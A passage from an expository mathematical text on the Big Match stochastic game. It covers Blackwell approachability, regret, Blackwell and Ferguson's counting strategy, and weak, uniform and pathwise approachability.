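Every two days, half of the remaining probability moves to the absorbing state that pays 0. Player 1 scores a point only by getting through a day of mixing without quitting, which happens with probability 1/2 on day 2, 1/4 on day 4, 1/8 on day 6 and so on. The expected total is therefore less than one point however long the game lasts, so the expected average after $T$ days is less than $1/T$ and tends to 0, the lowest payoff in the game.

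After 100 days, the expected average is below 0.01. In the repeated guessing game, the same strategy guarantees an expected average of at least 0.45 over 100 days against any opponent, because Blackwell's bound on the expected shortfall there is $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

On each day of mixing, the expected payoff is exactly 1/2, so Player 1 meets the half-space condition for that day. But if Player 1 stays, the payoff is half a point above the goal for one day, and if Player 1 quits, it is half a point below the goal on that day and every later day. The one-stage table gives the two outcomes equal weight.

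Player 1 can reach the target, as Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy proves, but cannot do so by using the one-stage payoff table to guide play.

### Regret

No strategy lets Player 1 avoid regret in the Big Match. Suppose Player 2 tosses a fair coin every day. Player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 each day while play continues, and quitting fixes the payoff at 1 or 0 with equal probability. Every strategy therefore has an expected average payoff of exactly 1/2.

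Now compare this with the better, in hindsight, of two simple plans, which are to quit on day one and to stay forever. If the coin gives L on day one, quitting that day earns 1 on every day. If it gives R, staying forever is better and earns 1 on the first day and 1/2 in expectation on each of the others. The better plan earns

$$\frac12 \cdot 1 + \frac12\left(\frac12 + \frac{1}{2T}\right) = \frac34 + \frac{1}{4T}$$

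per day in expectation. So Player 1's expected regret is slightly more than 1/4 per day, no matter how long the game is. In the repeated guessing game, the same coin causes a regret of only about $0.4/\sqrt T$, or 0.04 after 100 days.

The earlier derivation of a no-regret strategy fails at the response form, because a best response can now earn less on a given day than a fixed plan. In the Big Match, suppose Player 2 picks L on day one and Player 1 stays. Quitting on day one would have earned 1 every day from then on, while a best response to a fair coin earns 1/2. Player 1 cannot make up the difference, because it is too late to quit on day one.

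Player 1 cannot meet a standard that compares the player with every possible quitting date. Staying while Player 2 picks R and quitting on the first L earns 1 every day against any sequence of picks. Against the coin, Player 1's regret by this standard is 1/2 per day.

### Games in which play keeps returning

Blackwell's theorem fails here because some moves are irreversible, not because the game has several states. Suppose that a guess of L in the Big Match locks the payoff for $K$ days instead of forever, after which Player 1 can choose again. With $K = 1$, this is the guessing game. With a larger $K$, the game has several states, because the state must record the locked payoff and the number of days left.

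Mixing evenly on every free day is still a bad idea if $K$ is large. Against R, a free day and any lock that follows it last $(K+1)/2$ days on average, and Player 1 expects half a point in total from them. That is $1/(K+1)$ points per day, or about 0.03 for $K = 30$.

Player 1 does better by guessing L with probability $1/(K+1)$ on each free day. Relative to the goal of 1/2 a day, a guess of L gains or loses $K/2$ points and a guess of R gains or loses half a point. Weighted by their probabilities, the two are equal:

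$$\frac{1}{K+1}\cdot\frac K2 = \frac{K}{K+1}\cdot\frac12.$$

Exactly one of the two guesses is right on any day, so the expected gains and losses cancel whichever column Player 2 picks, and the average converges to 1/2.

Longer locks slow convergence, however. After $n$ days, the root-mean-square gap between the average and 1/2 is about $\sqrt{(K+1)/(8n)}$. To bring it down to 0.05, Player 1 needs about 100 days if $K = 1$, 1,550 days if $K = 30$ and 18,300 days if $K = 365$. The number of days needed grows without limit as $K$ does.

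Shimkin and Shwartz (1993), in *Guaranteed Performance Regions in Markovian Systems with Competing Decision Makers*, proved a general theorem for games in which play keeps returning to one state, which they call state 0. In the simplest version of their assumption, payoffs are bounded and there is a number $M$ such that, from every state and for every pair of stationary strategies without randomization, the expected time until play next reaches state 0 is at most $M$. If the game has finitely many states, it is enough that state 0 is recurrent under each such pair, which is often easy to check from the possible transitions.

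Their method treats the whole cycle between two visits to state 0 as if it were one day. If the players use the strategies $\sigma$ and $\tau$ during a cycle, its payoff is

$$\varphi(\sigma,\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{total payoff in the cycle}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{length of the cycle}]}.$$

Each time play reaches state 0, Player 1 checks the average so far. If it is outside $C$, Player 1 picks a strategy $\sigma$ for which $\varphi(\sigma,\tau)$ lies on $C$'s side of the separating hyperplane for every $\tau$, and uses it until the next visit. In the game with locks of $K$ days, the free days correspond to state 0, and this condition requires a probability of $1/(K+1)$ when the average is below 1/2.

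Recurrence restores the conditions for Blackwell's proof. Every cycle begins in the same situation, so the same cycle payoffs are available each time, and Player 1 can make up for a bad cycle in later ones. A cycle may be long, but the recurrence assumption bounds the expected square of its length, so its share of the average shrinks as the number of days grows. Shimkin and Shwartz then use the squared-distance inequality from Blackwell's proof, replacing $n$ with the number of days up to the $k$-th return.

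For a closed convex set $C$, they show exactly when Player 1 can approach it. Each stationary strategy of Player 2 determines a set of long-run averages, made up of those Player 1 can produce with stationary strategies and their mixtures. Player 1 can approach $C$ if and only if every such set meets $C$. If one of them misses $C$, Player 2 can exclude $C$ by playing the corresponding strategy. So closed convex sets remain determined when the game has states, meaning that either Player 1 can approach $C$ or Player 2 can exclude it.

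Shimkin and Shwartz illustrate the theorem with a queue. A server chooses between slow and fast service when the queue is empty and cannot switch until the queue is empty again. Customers who find others waiting may leave, which the server cannot control. The payoff's two coordinates are the number of customers served per time slot and the cost of fast service.

Suppose a customer arrives in a slot with probability 0.4, slow service succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs nothing, and fast service always succeeds and costs 1 per attempt. If customers join only when the queue is empty, slow service handles 0.22 customers per slot and fast service handles 0.29, at an average cost of 0.29. If all customers join, either mode handles 0.4. By the theorem, the server can guarantee a long-run average of at least 0.25 customers per slot at a cost of at most 0.125. Neither mode achieves this alone,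 so the server has to watch the averages and use fast service for some cycles when too many customers stay away.

Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to a Player 1 who initially does not know the payoffs or the transition probabilities. They assume a state $s^*$ and a finite number $N$ such that the expected square of the time until play reaches $s^*$ is below $N$, from every state and for all strategies, including history-dependent ones. Player 1 runs a separate learning algorithm for each of finitely many directions in which the average may need to move. Each time play returns to $s^*$, Player 1 follows the algorithm whose direction is closest to the one required. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, finitely many directions are enough to bring the average within $\varepsilon$ of a target that satisfies the cycle version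 of the half-space condition. Player 1 can learn by trial because play keeps returning to $s^*$.

Mannor and Shimkin's earlier report *Generalized Approachability Results for Stochastic Games with a Single Reachable State* (2000) weakens the assumption that every pair of strategies leads back to the same state. It requires only that at least one player can guarantee a return to a particular state from every state.

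Milman (2006), in *Approachable sets of vector payoffs in stochastic games*, used time windows of increasing length instead of cycles. Kalathil, Borkar and Jain (2014), in *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs*, report that in each window Player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy for a stochastic game of that length. They describe Milman's assumptions as less restrictive than those of Shimkin and Shwartz. According to Flesch and colleagues, Milman's result is limited to ergodic games, in which play visits every state infinitely often whatever the players do, and gives no geometric description of the approachable sets.

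Kalathil and colleagues object that cycles cause slow convergence and large fluctuations if play rarely returns to the chosen state, as in the game with long locks. In their method, Player 1 reconsiders every day. For this they assume that every pair of stationary strategies leads to a single class of recurrent states, and they change the order of moves so that Player 2 sees Player 1's action before choosing.

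Regret is harder to avoid in a game with states, even if the states recur. Mannor and Shimkin studied this problem in *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes* (2003), under recurrence conditions that amount to the reachability of a fixed state. Their benchmark is the payoff of a best response to stationary strategies of Player 2 that fit the observed frequencies of states and actions. Because it depends only on these frequencies, it gives a plan no credit for good luck in the first stage.

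Player 1 cannot always reach this benchmark, but can always reach its lower convex hull, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. This weaker benchmark is never below the value of the game, and in irreducible games it is strictly above the value whenever Player 2's observed frequencies differ from those of a worst-case strategy. If Player 2 alone controls the transitions, Player 1 can reach the original benchmark.

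The Big Match has no state to which play keeps returning. Play never returns to the initial state after Player 1 quits, and it cannot move between the two absorbing states. The difficulty arises because play can get stuck in different states. A single absorbing state would be harmless if play were certain to reach it within a bounded expected time, because it could then serve as state 0 and the average payoff would converge to its payoff whatever the players did.

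*Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning typically needs to visit each state infinitely often, which is impossible in absorbing games. Mannor and Shimkin consider exact conditions for approachability extremely hard to obtain without any recurrence assumption, and suggest that this is because the value of a scalar-payoff game may depend on its starting state. In the Big Match, for example, the value is 1/2 before Player 1 quits and either 1 or 0 afterwards.

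## Optimal play in the Big Match

Player 2 can play the Big Match simply by tossing a fair coin every day. As before, this holds Player 1 to an expected average payoff of exactly 1/2, whatever Player 1 does. Player 2 doesn't need to remember past play or know how long the game will last.

No strategy lets Player 2 hold the payoff below 1/2. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) gives a short argument. Suppose Player 1 knows Player 2's strategy, and let $q_t$ be the probability that Player 2 picks L on day $t$ if Player 1 always stays. If $q_t$ never exceeds 1/2, Player 1 stays forever and has an expected payoff of $1-q_t \ge 1/2$ every day. Otherwise, Player 1 quits on the first day that $q_t$ exceeds 1/2. The expected payoff is then at least 1/2 on each day before quitting and more than 1/2 on each day from then on.

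This reply depends on knowing what Player 2 plans to do. It is harder to find a single strategy that earns 1/2, or close to it, whatever Player 2 does.

### When the players know the end

Suppose $n$ days are left, counting today, and Player 1 can secure an expected 1/2 a day from tomorrow on. If Player 1 quits today with probability $p$, the expected total over the $n$ days is

$$pn + (1-p)\,\frac{n-1}{2} \ \text{ against L}, \qquad (1-p)\left(1 + \frac{n-1}{2}\right) \ \text{ against R}.$$

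The two are equal when $pn = 1-p$, which means

$$p = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

and both then come to $n/2$. On the last day this is the even mix of the guessing game, which secures 1/2. Working backwards from there, Player 1 can secure 1/2 a day in a game of any known length. Renault uses the same backward calculation, due to Shapley, to show that both players have optimal Markov strategies in every stochastic game of known length.

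In a game of $T$ days, the probability of quitting starts at $1/(T+1)$ and rises to 1/2 on the last day. The chance of staying through the first $t-1$ days is

$$\frac{T}{T+1}\cdot\frac{T-1}{T}\cdots\frac{T-t+2}{T-t+3} = \frac{T-t+2}{T+1},$$

and Player 1 then quits on day $t$ with probability $1/(T-t+2)$. The product is $1/(T+1)$ for every $t$, and the chance of never quitting is also $1/(T+1)$. So Player 1 could just as well draw one of $T+1$ equally likely plans before the game, namely to quit on a particular day or not at all.

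With three days there are four plans. Their total payoffs against three possible sequences of picks are as follows.

| Player 2's picks | Quit on day 1 | Quit on day 2 | Quit on day 3 | Never quit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| R, R, R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| L, R, L | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The plans' mean score is the same for every sequence of picks. An L on day $s$ gives $T-s+1$ points to the one plan that quits that day and nothing to the others. An R on day $s$ gives one point to each of the $T-s+1$ plans that have not quit by the end of that day. Changing a pick from L to R therefore leaves the total unchanged.

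The strategy works only for the game length it was designed for. Suppose Player 1 prepares for 100 days but the game stops after 10. If Player 2 picks L every day, Player 1 averages only 0.054 per day, because the chance of having quit by day 10 is 10/101. Suppose instead that the game goes on for 1,000 days, and Player 1 stays from day 101 on if still able to choose. If Player 2 picks R for the first 100 days and L from then on, Player 1 expects 50 points in the first 100 days and none afterwards, an average of 0.05 per day.

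### Discounted payoffs

With discounting at rate $\lambda$, every day before quitting looks the same to Player 1, so a stationary strategy is enough. Today's payoff has weight $\lambda$ and everything after today has weight $1-\lambda$. If the future is worth 1/2, quitting with probability $p$ earns

$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{1-\lambda}{2} \ \text{ against L}, \qquad (1-p)\,\frac{1+\lambda}{2} \ \text{ against R}.$$

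These are equal when $p = (1-p)\lambda$, so

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

and both payoffs are then 1/2. At $\lambda = 0.01$, Player 1 quits with probability 1/101 every day, which is also the first-day probability in a 100-day game. The match is not a coincidence. Discounting has the same effect on expected payoffs as a game that stops after each day with probability $\lambda$. Such a game has $1/\lambda$ days left on average, counting today, however long it has already lasted, and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ is $1/(n+1)$ with $n = 1/\lambda$.

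Like the plan for 100 days, this strategy fails if the horizon is much longer than Player 1 planned for. If Player 1 quits with probability 1/101 every day, Player 1 stays for 100 days on average. If Player 2 always picks R, Player 1 then scores at most 100 points in expectation, or 0.01 a day over 10,000 days.

### Why Player 1 cannot ignore the past

When Player 1 does not know when the game will end, he might look for a schedule of quitting probabilities that works for all long games. If Player 2 had to pick L with the same probability $q$ every day, Player 1 could toss a fair coin before the game and either quit on day one or stay forever. The expected payoff on every day would be $q/2 + (1-q)/2 = 1/2$. But Player 2 can defeat this plan by picking R on day one and L on every later day. If Player 1 quits, the payoff is 0 forever, and if Player 1 stays, the payoff is 1 on day one and 0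 on every later day.

Every Markov strategy has a weakness of this kind. Let $p_t$ be the probability that Player 1 quits on day $t$, given that they have not quit before. Because the strategy is Markov, $p_t$ does not depend on Player 2's picks, so Player 2 can calculate every $p_t$ in advance.

If the sum of the $p_t$ is infinite, Player 2 always picks R. The chance that Player 1 is still playing after $T$ days is

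$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t) \le e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_T)},$$

which tends to 0. Player 1 eventually quits against R with probability one, and the expected average tends to 0.

If the sum is finite, take any small $\delta > 0$ and a day $D$ after which the remaining $p_t$ add up to at most $\delta$. Player 2 picks R through day $D$ and L from then on. Player 1 can earn at most $D$ points by day $D$. After that, Player 1 earns points only by quitting against L, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The expected average over $T$ days is therefore at most

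$$\frac{D}{T} + \delta,$$

and the first term vanishes as $T$ grows. Since $\delta$ can be as small as Player 2 likes, Player 1 guarantees only 0, the lowest payoff in the game. Stationary strategies are included, because a constant $p_t$ has an infinite sum if it is positive and a sum of zero otherwise.

Two schedules show the dilemma. With $p_t = 1/(t+1)$, the quitting probabilities have an infinite sum, and if Player 2 always picks R, Player 1 averages about 0.0065 over 1,000 days. With $p_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, Player 1 has an even chance of never quitting. But the probability that Player 1 quits after day 49 is only 0.01, so Player 2 can pick R for 49 days and L afterwards, and Player 1's average falls towards 0.01.

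No finite automaton, a device that picks actions using a fixed finite number of memory states, guarantees more than 0 here either, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016) recall in *The Big Match in Small Space*. According to *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025), similar limits apply with discounting if Player 1 does not know the rate. For small enough $\varepsilon$, no single strategy of either kind comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum at every low rate.

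*The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* describes this puzzle in terms of sunk costs. Points already won or lost do not affect what Player 1 can earn from now on, and Player 2's earlier choices do not restrict later ones. It therefore seems that a good strategy should ignore the past. But strategies that ignore the past earn nothing, so there seems to be no good strategy.

The flaw is treating the guarantee as a fresh problem each day. Player 1 needs a strategy whose average from day one is acceptable at every late date. Player 2 has to pick R many times to exhaust a schedule's quitting probability, and each R gives Player 1 a point as long as Player 1 stays. These points can offset some later days at 0. Player 1 can keep count of them and become more willing to quit once they run out, which a Markov strategy cannot do.

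### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy uses a single running count. Let $k$ be the number of R's minus the number of L's that Player 2 has picked so far, and fix a whole number $N$. On each day, Player 1 quits with probability

$$\frac{1}{(k+N+1)^2}.$$

On the first day $k = 0$, so Player 1 quits with probability $1/(N+1)^2$. This probability falls when Player 2 picks R and rises when Player 2 picks L. If $k$ reaches $-N$, Player 1 quits for certain.

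Renault explains the idea in terms of risk. If Player 2 has mostly picked R, Player 1 has been scoring and has little reason to take the irreversible step. If Player 2 has mostly picked L, Player 1 has earned little, but Player 2 has risked giving away a payoff of 1 forever, and Player 1 now increases that risk.

With $N = 1$, Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy agrees with the schedule $1/(t+1)^2$ as long as Player 2 picks only R. Once Player 2 starts picking L, the strategy raises the probability of quitting again, while the schedule keeps lowering it.

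The sign of the count matters, and authors label the actions differently. The 1968 version, which Appalachian State University's *Mathematics In Depth* quotes, calls the actions 0 and 1. Predicting 1 is irreversible, and the count is the excess of 0's over 1's. A choice of 1 is L here and a choice of 0 is R, so the count is the number of R's minus the number of L's. With the opposite sign, Player 1 would become more likely to quit after each R. Player 2 could then pick R every day, and Player 1 would quit by day $N+1$ at the latest and earn 0 forever.

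### Why the strategy works

Write $m = k+N+1$, so that Player 1 quits with probability $1/m^2$. The proof assigns a worth to each situation. The worth is 1 once Player 1 has quit against L and 0 once Player 1 has quit against R. While play continues, it is

$$w(m) = \frac{m-1}{2m} = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2m},$$

which is always less than 1/2 but gets close to it when $m$ is large.

Suppose $m$ is at least 2 and Player 2 picks L today. Player 1 either quits and has a worth of 1, or stays and $m$ drops by one. The expected worth tomorrow is

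$$\frac{1}{m^2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m^2}\right)\frac{m-2}{2(m-1)} = \frac{2 + (m+1)(m-2)}{2m^2} = \frac{m-1}{2m}.$$

If Player 2 picks R instead, quitting brings a worth of 0 and staying raises $m$ by one, so the expected worth tomorrow is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m^2}\right)\frac{m}{2(m+1)} = \frac{m-1}{2m}.$$

Both are equal to today's worth. When $m = 1$, today's worth is 0 and Player 1 quits for certain, so the worth either stays at 0 or jumps to 1. It follows that Player 2 cannot make the expected worth fall on any day. It starts at $w(N+1)$, so it is always at least

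$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)}.$$

These equations also explain the square in the quitting probability. When Player 1 stays, the worth $w$ changes by only about $1/(2m^2)$, but when Player 1 quits, it jumps by about 1/2. For the expected gains and losses to cancel, Player 1 must quit with probability about $1/m^2$. Under the even mix of the one-day game, Player 1 would quit far too often.

We still need to connect the worth with the points Player 1 earns. Player 2 may randomize or react to the past, but only histories in which Player 1 has stayed matter. Any strategy of Player 2 therefore amounts to a probability distribution over fixed sequences of L's and R's, so we only need to prove the guarantee for each sequence.

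While play continues, $k$ never falls below $-N$, so after $s$ days of staying, the number of R's is at least $(s-N)/2$. Each R gives Player 1 one point, so Player 1 has earned at least 1/2 per day, minus a total of $N/2$ that does not grow with $s$.

Now replace the actual payoffs with simpler ones. Credit Player 1 with 1/2 on every day of staying, and with 1 or 0 on the day of quitting and on all later days, depending on whether Player 2 picked L or R on the day of quitting. Over $T$ days, the actual total is at most $N/2$ below the credited total. The expected credit on any day is at least the expected worth after that day, because $w$ is below 1/2. So

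$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g_T] \ge \frac{N}{2(N+1)} - \frac{N}{2T}$$

for every $T$ and every strategy of Player 2. As $T$ grows, the last term disappears. As $N$ grows, the first term tends to 1/2.

Player 1 can thus guarantee any number below 1/2 in all sufficiently long games without knowing how long the game will last. Renault uses the term "uniform value" for a number that both players can guarantee in this sense, up to any small error. For the Big Match, it is 1/2. Elon Kohlberg extended the construction to all absorbing games in 1974.

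The bound carries over to discounting, because a discounted average is itself a weighted average of the finite averages $\bar g_T$, with weights $\lambda^2 T(1-\lambda)^{T-1}$. Averaging the bound with these weights gives

$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)} - \frac{\lambda N}{2},$$

so $1/\lambda$ takes the place of $T$. A strategy for one value of $N$ therefore works at all low discount rates as well as over all long horizons.

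The rule is also useful outside the Big Match. *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game* (Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1987) studies a game in which the long-run average is always 0, so play is judged by the average of the running totals. Strategies that ignore the past fail there as well. The formula with $1/(k+N+1)^2$ brings Player 1 within $1/(N+1)$ of the value when the irreversible choice wins or loses one point.

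### Choosing N

With $N = 9$, Player 1 quits on the first day with probability 1/100 and guarantees a long-run average payoff of at least 0.45, though the exact average depends on how Player 2 plays.

| Player 2's picks | Expected long-run average for $N=9$ |
|---|---|
| Always L | 1 |
| Always R | 0.90 |
| Fair coin every day | 0.50 |
| L, R, L, R, … | 0.45 |
| Nine L's, then always R | 0.45 |

The last row is easy to follow by hand. On the first nine days, Player 1 quits with probability 1/100, 1/81, 1/64 and so on up to 1/4. The chance of staying on all nine days is 0.55. On day 10, $m$ is 1, so Player 1 quits for certain, and Player 2 picks R. Player 1 therefore gets 1 forever with probability 0.45 and 0 forever otherwise. The expected payoff equals the strategy's guarantee, so the guarantee for $N=9$ cannot be any higher. Because the guarantee concerns only the expectation, an average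 of 0.45 can come from a gamble between 0 and 1.

The trick that defeats Markov strategies works badly here. Suppose Player 2 picks R for 1,000 days and then switches to L. At the switch, Player 1 has about a 90 percent chance of still being in the game, with 1,000 points. If Player 1 keeps staying, the average remains above 1/2 until day 2,000, when Player 2 has picked L as often as R. By then $m$ is back at 10. Nine more L's bring it down to 1, and Player 1 quits on day 2,010 at the latest. If Player 2 is still picking L when Player 1 quits, Player 1 has about a 90 percent chance of ending up with a payoff of 1 every day from then on.

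With $N = 99$, the guarantee rises to 0.495 and the first quitting probability falls to 1/10,000, but the deduction $N/(2T)$ takes longer to shrink. It is below 0.005 after 900 days for $N = 9$, but only after 9,900 days for $N = 99$. Over the first 100 days, the bound for $N = 99$ is zero, and Player 1 can do almost that badly, averaging about 0.04 if Player 2 picks L every day. With $N = 9$, Player 1 would average 0.92 against the same picks, having quit by day 10.

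If Player 1 roughly knows the horizon $T$, choosing $N+1$ close to $\sqrt T$ guarantees about $1/2 - 1/\sqrt T$. This guarantee is 0.405 for 100 days and 0.490 for 10,000. If Player 1 knows the horizon exactly, the earlier strategy guarantees the full 1/2.

### Why no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2

Player 1 can get as close to 1/2 as desired by increasing $N$, but no strategy gets all the way. It is easy to see that no strategy can secure 1/2 for two different horizons. In a game of $T$ days, suppose Player 1 quits on the first day with a probability $p$ above $1/(T+1)$. Player 2 picks R that day and tosses a fair coin from then on, and Player 1's expected total is

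$$(1-p)\,\frac{T+1}{2} < \frac T2.$$

If $p$ is below $1/(T+1)$, Player 2 picks L on the first day and uses the coin after that, and the total again falls short. So $p$ must be exactly $1/(T+1)$, which depends on $T$.

No strategy of Player 1 can fall slightly short at every date and still make up the difference in the limit. If the strategy's probability of quitting is always zero, whatever Player 2 has picked, Player 2 can hold Player 1 to a payoff of 0 by always picking L.

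Otherwise there is a shortest list of picks after which Player 1 quits with some positive probability $p$. Player 2 goes through this list, and because no shorter list makes Player 1 quit, Player 1 is certain to be still in the game at the end of it. Player 2 then picks R once and tosses a fair coin every day after that. With probability $p$, Player 1 has quit against R and earns 0 forever. With probability $1-p$, play continues and Player 1 expects 1/2 a day. The long-run expected average is

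$$\frac{1-p}{2},$$

which is less than 1/2. The first few days make no difference to this limit, since their number is fixed.

Player 1 therefore has to accept some loss. Player 1 must risk quitting at some point, or Player 2 can pick L forever, but Player 2 can pick R the first time Player 1 takes that risk. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy makes that first risk small. With $N = 9$, Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 0.495 by picking R on day one and tossing a coin afterwards.

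### When the average does not start on day one

The guarantee of nearly 1/2 relies on counting every day from the start. In Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, early R's offset later L's, which makes sense only if the early days stay in the average. Neyman shows how much the guarantee depends on including them.

He studies a broad class of rules for weighing an infinite sequence of payoffs. Each rule assigns a weight to every set of days. The set of all days has weight 1, and shifting a set by one day does not change its weight. Any single day therefore has weight zero, and only the long run counts. The usual long-run average is one such rule. Another gives weight only to longer and longer blocks of days, spaced far apart.

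For every strategy of Player 1 and every positive number, some rule in this class and some fixed sequence of picks together hold the payoff below that number. To find them, let Player 2 draw each pick independently at random, with a small probability $p$ of L. However Player 1 chooses when to quit, the chance of quitting against L is at most $p$. With probability one, the infinite random sequence also contains runs of L of every length. So some particular sequence contains all these runs and makes Player 1 quit against L with probability below $3p$. A rule that puts all its weight on the runs gives Player 1 nothing for staying, so the payoff is below $3p$.

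In this argument, the rule depends on Player 1's strategy. Neyman also constructs a single rule, fixed before Player 1 chooses a strategy, under which Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0. Player 2 still cannot guarantee keeping the payoff below 1/2, so the Big Match has no value under this rule.

Mixtures give intermediate results. If the usual average has weight $\alpha$ and Neyman's rule has weight $1-\alpha$, the most that Player 1 can guarantee, up to an arbitrarily small error, is

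$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is 1/2 when $\alpha = 1$ and 1/3 when the two rules have equal weight. Player 1 secures it by playing as if staying against R gave a payoff of $\alpha$ instead of 1, since Player 2 can arrange for those payoffs to fall on days that Neyman's rule ignores. A payoff of 1 from quitting against L keeps its full weight because it continues through every later block.

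## Three meanings of approaching a set

In the Big Match, Player 1 can bring the expected average payoff close to 1/2 without knowing when the game will end. In an ordinary repeated game, Blackwell's strategy also ensures that the average Player 1 actually receives settles near the target. Guarantees can therefore differ in whether Player 1 knows the length of the game and whether they cover the expected or the realized average. These differences don't matter for convex sets in Blackwell's setting, but they do once an action is irreversible.

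### The definitions

Write $\sigma$ for a strategy of Player 1 and $\tau$ for one of Player 2. Flesch and colleagues call a convex set $C$ weakly approachable if

$$\forall \varepsilon>0\;\; \exists N\;\; \forall n\ge N\;\; \exists \sigma\;\; \forall \tau:\quad d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\tau}[\bar g_n],\, C\big)\le \varepsilon.$$

Player 1 learns the horizon $n$ before choosing $\sigma$ and can use a different strategy for each horizon. The set is uniformly approachable if

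$$\forall \varepsilon>0\;\; \exists \sigma\;\; \exists N\;\; \forall n\ge N\;\; \forall \tau:\quad d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\tau}[\bar g_n],\, C\big)\le \varepsilon.$$

Only the position of "$\exists\sigma$" has changed. Player 1 now chooses $\sigma$ before $n$, so one strategy has to work for every horizon from $N$ on, while Player 2 may still tailor $\tau$ to the horizon. Finally, $C$ is pathwise approachable if

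$$\forall \varepsilon>0\;\; \exists \sigma\;\; \exists N\;\; \forall \tau:\quad \mathbb{P}_{\sigma,\tau}\big(d(\bar g_n, C)\ge\varepsilon \text{ for some } n\ge N\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this condition requires at least a 99 percent chance that the realized average stays within 0.01 of $C$ on every day from day $N$ on.

Each kind of approachability has a matching kind of excludability, in which Player 2 approaches, in the same sense, the set of points at least a fixed distance from $C$.

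For convex sets, pathwise approachability implies uniform approachability, which implies weak approachability. If the realized average is close to $C$ with probability near one, its expected distance from $C$ is small, because payoffs are bounded. Since $C$ is convex, the distance from the expected average to $C$ is no larger than that expected distance. The second implication holds because a uniform strategy also works when the horizon is known.

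Perchet (2011) points out in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* that convexity matters here. If the average is −1 or 1 with equal probability, it always lies in the set $\{-1, 1\}$, but its expectation, 0, does not.

### Why the three agree in an ordinary repeated game

Restarting in blocks, as described above, turns an expected guarantee for a known horizon into one for an unknown horizon. It also makes the guarantee pathwise. The mean of the blocks' expected averages is close to $C$, and after $K$ blocks the realized average differs from that mean by an amount of order $1/\sqrt K$, because the random errors in different blocks largely cancel.

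To get a single strategy for every $\varepsilon$, Player 1 can use the doubling trick, but doubling after every block can fail if the strategy for each horizon is good only at the end of that horizon. Suppose Player 1 can choose a payoff of 1 or −1 each day and the target is {0}. For an even horizon, choosing 1 in the first half and −1 in the second gives a final average of exactly 0. With doubling blocks, however, the average would rise to about 1/3 in the middle of every block. Player 1 avoids this by using each length many times before doubling it, so that an unfinished block is always a small part of the game.

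Perchet's survey *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* warns that chaining strategies together in this way may fail for non-convex sets. If the target is $\{-1, 1\}$, half of the blocks could average −1 and the other half 1, so the overall average would be 0.

### When only the expectation is on target

Flesch and colleagues use a game to show that the expected average payoff can approach a set when the realized average does not. Player 1 has only two actions, both quitting actions, with payoffs −1 and 1, and the target set is {0}. If Player 1 chooses between the actions with a fair coin on the first day, the expected average is 0 at every date, so {0} is uniformly approachable. But the realized average is always −1 or 1, so {0} is not pathwise approachable.

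The same gap appears in the Big Match with the target $[1/2, 1]$. Blackwell and Ferguson's counting strategy shows that this set is uniformly approachable. Suppose Player 2 tosses a fair coin every day. The count then moves up or down by one with equal probability, so with probability one it eventually reaches the level at which Player 1 quits for certain, unless Player 1 has already quit. The coin on the quitting day is independent of the past, so Player 1's payoff is 0 forever after with probability 1/2. A larger $N$ delays quitting but doesn't change this probability.

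The definition of an $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* also allows this gamble, even though it includes a guarantee for the endless game. This guarantee bounds the expected value of the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. In the gamble above, that level is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expectation is 1/2.

Against a fair coin, Player 1 could avoid the risk by staying forever, which makes the realized average converge to 1/2. The trouble is that Player 1 does not know that Player 2 will keep using a fair coin. For games that only Player 1 can end, Flesch and colleagues prove that a closed convex set $C$ is pathwise approachable if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

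- Player 1 has a quitting action whose payoff is in $C$ against every column.
- For every mixed action $y$ of Player 2, Player 1 has a mixture $x$ of non-quitting actions with $g(x,y)\in C$.

If Player 1 has such a quitting action, Player 1 uses it on the first day. If the condition on non-quitting actions holds, Player 1 follows Blackwell's strategy and never quits.

To see why one of the conditions must hold, suppose both fail. Then Player 2 has a mixed action $y$ against which all payoffs from non-quitting actions lie at least some $\delta > 0$ away from $C$. A small change in $y$ preserves this property, so we can assume that $y$ gives every column a probability of at least some $\eta > 0$. Player 2 plays $y$ every day. If Player 1 never quits, the average payoff ends up at least $\delta$ away from $C$. If Player 1 quits, the quitting action has a bad column, which Player 2 picks with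 probability at least $\eta$. So whatever strategy Player 1 uses, the average payoff misses $C$ with probability at least $\eta$.

In the Big Match, this criterion rules out every target $[c, 1]$ with $c > 0$, because quitting against R and staying against L both give a payoff of 0. Player 2 can pick R with probability $c/2$ every day. If Player 1 never quits, their average then converges to $c/2$, while quitting leads to 0 forever with probability $c/2$. So with probability at least $c/2$, the average ends up at least $c/2$ below the target. For $c = 1/2$, Player 1 has at least a 25 percent chance of a long-run average of 1/4 or less. Player 1 can guarantee almost 1/2 in expectation, but cannot guarantee any positive long-run average with probability near one.

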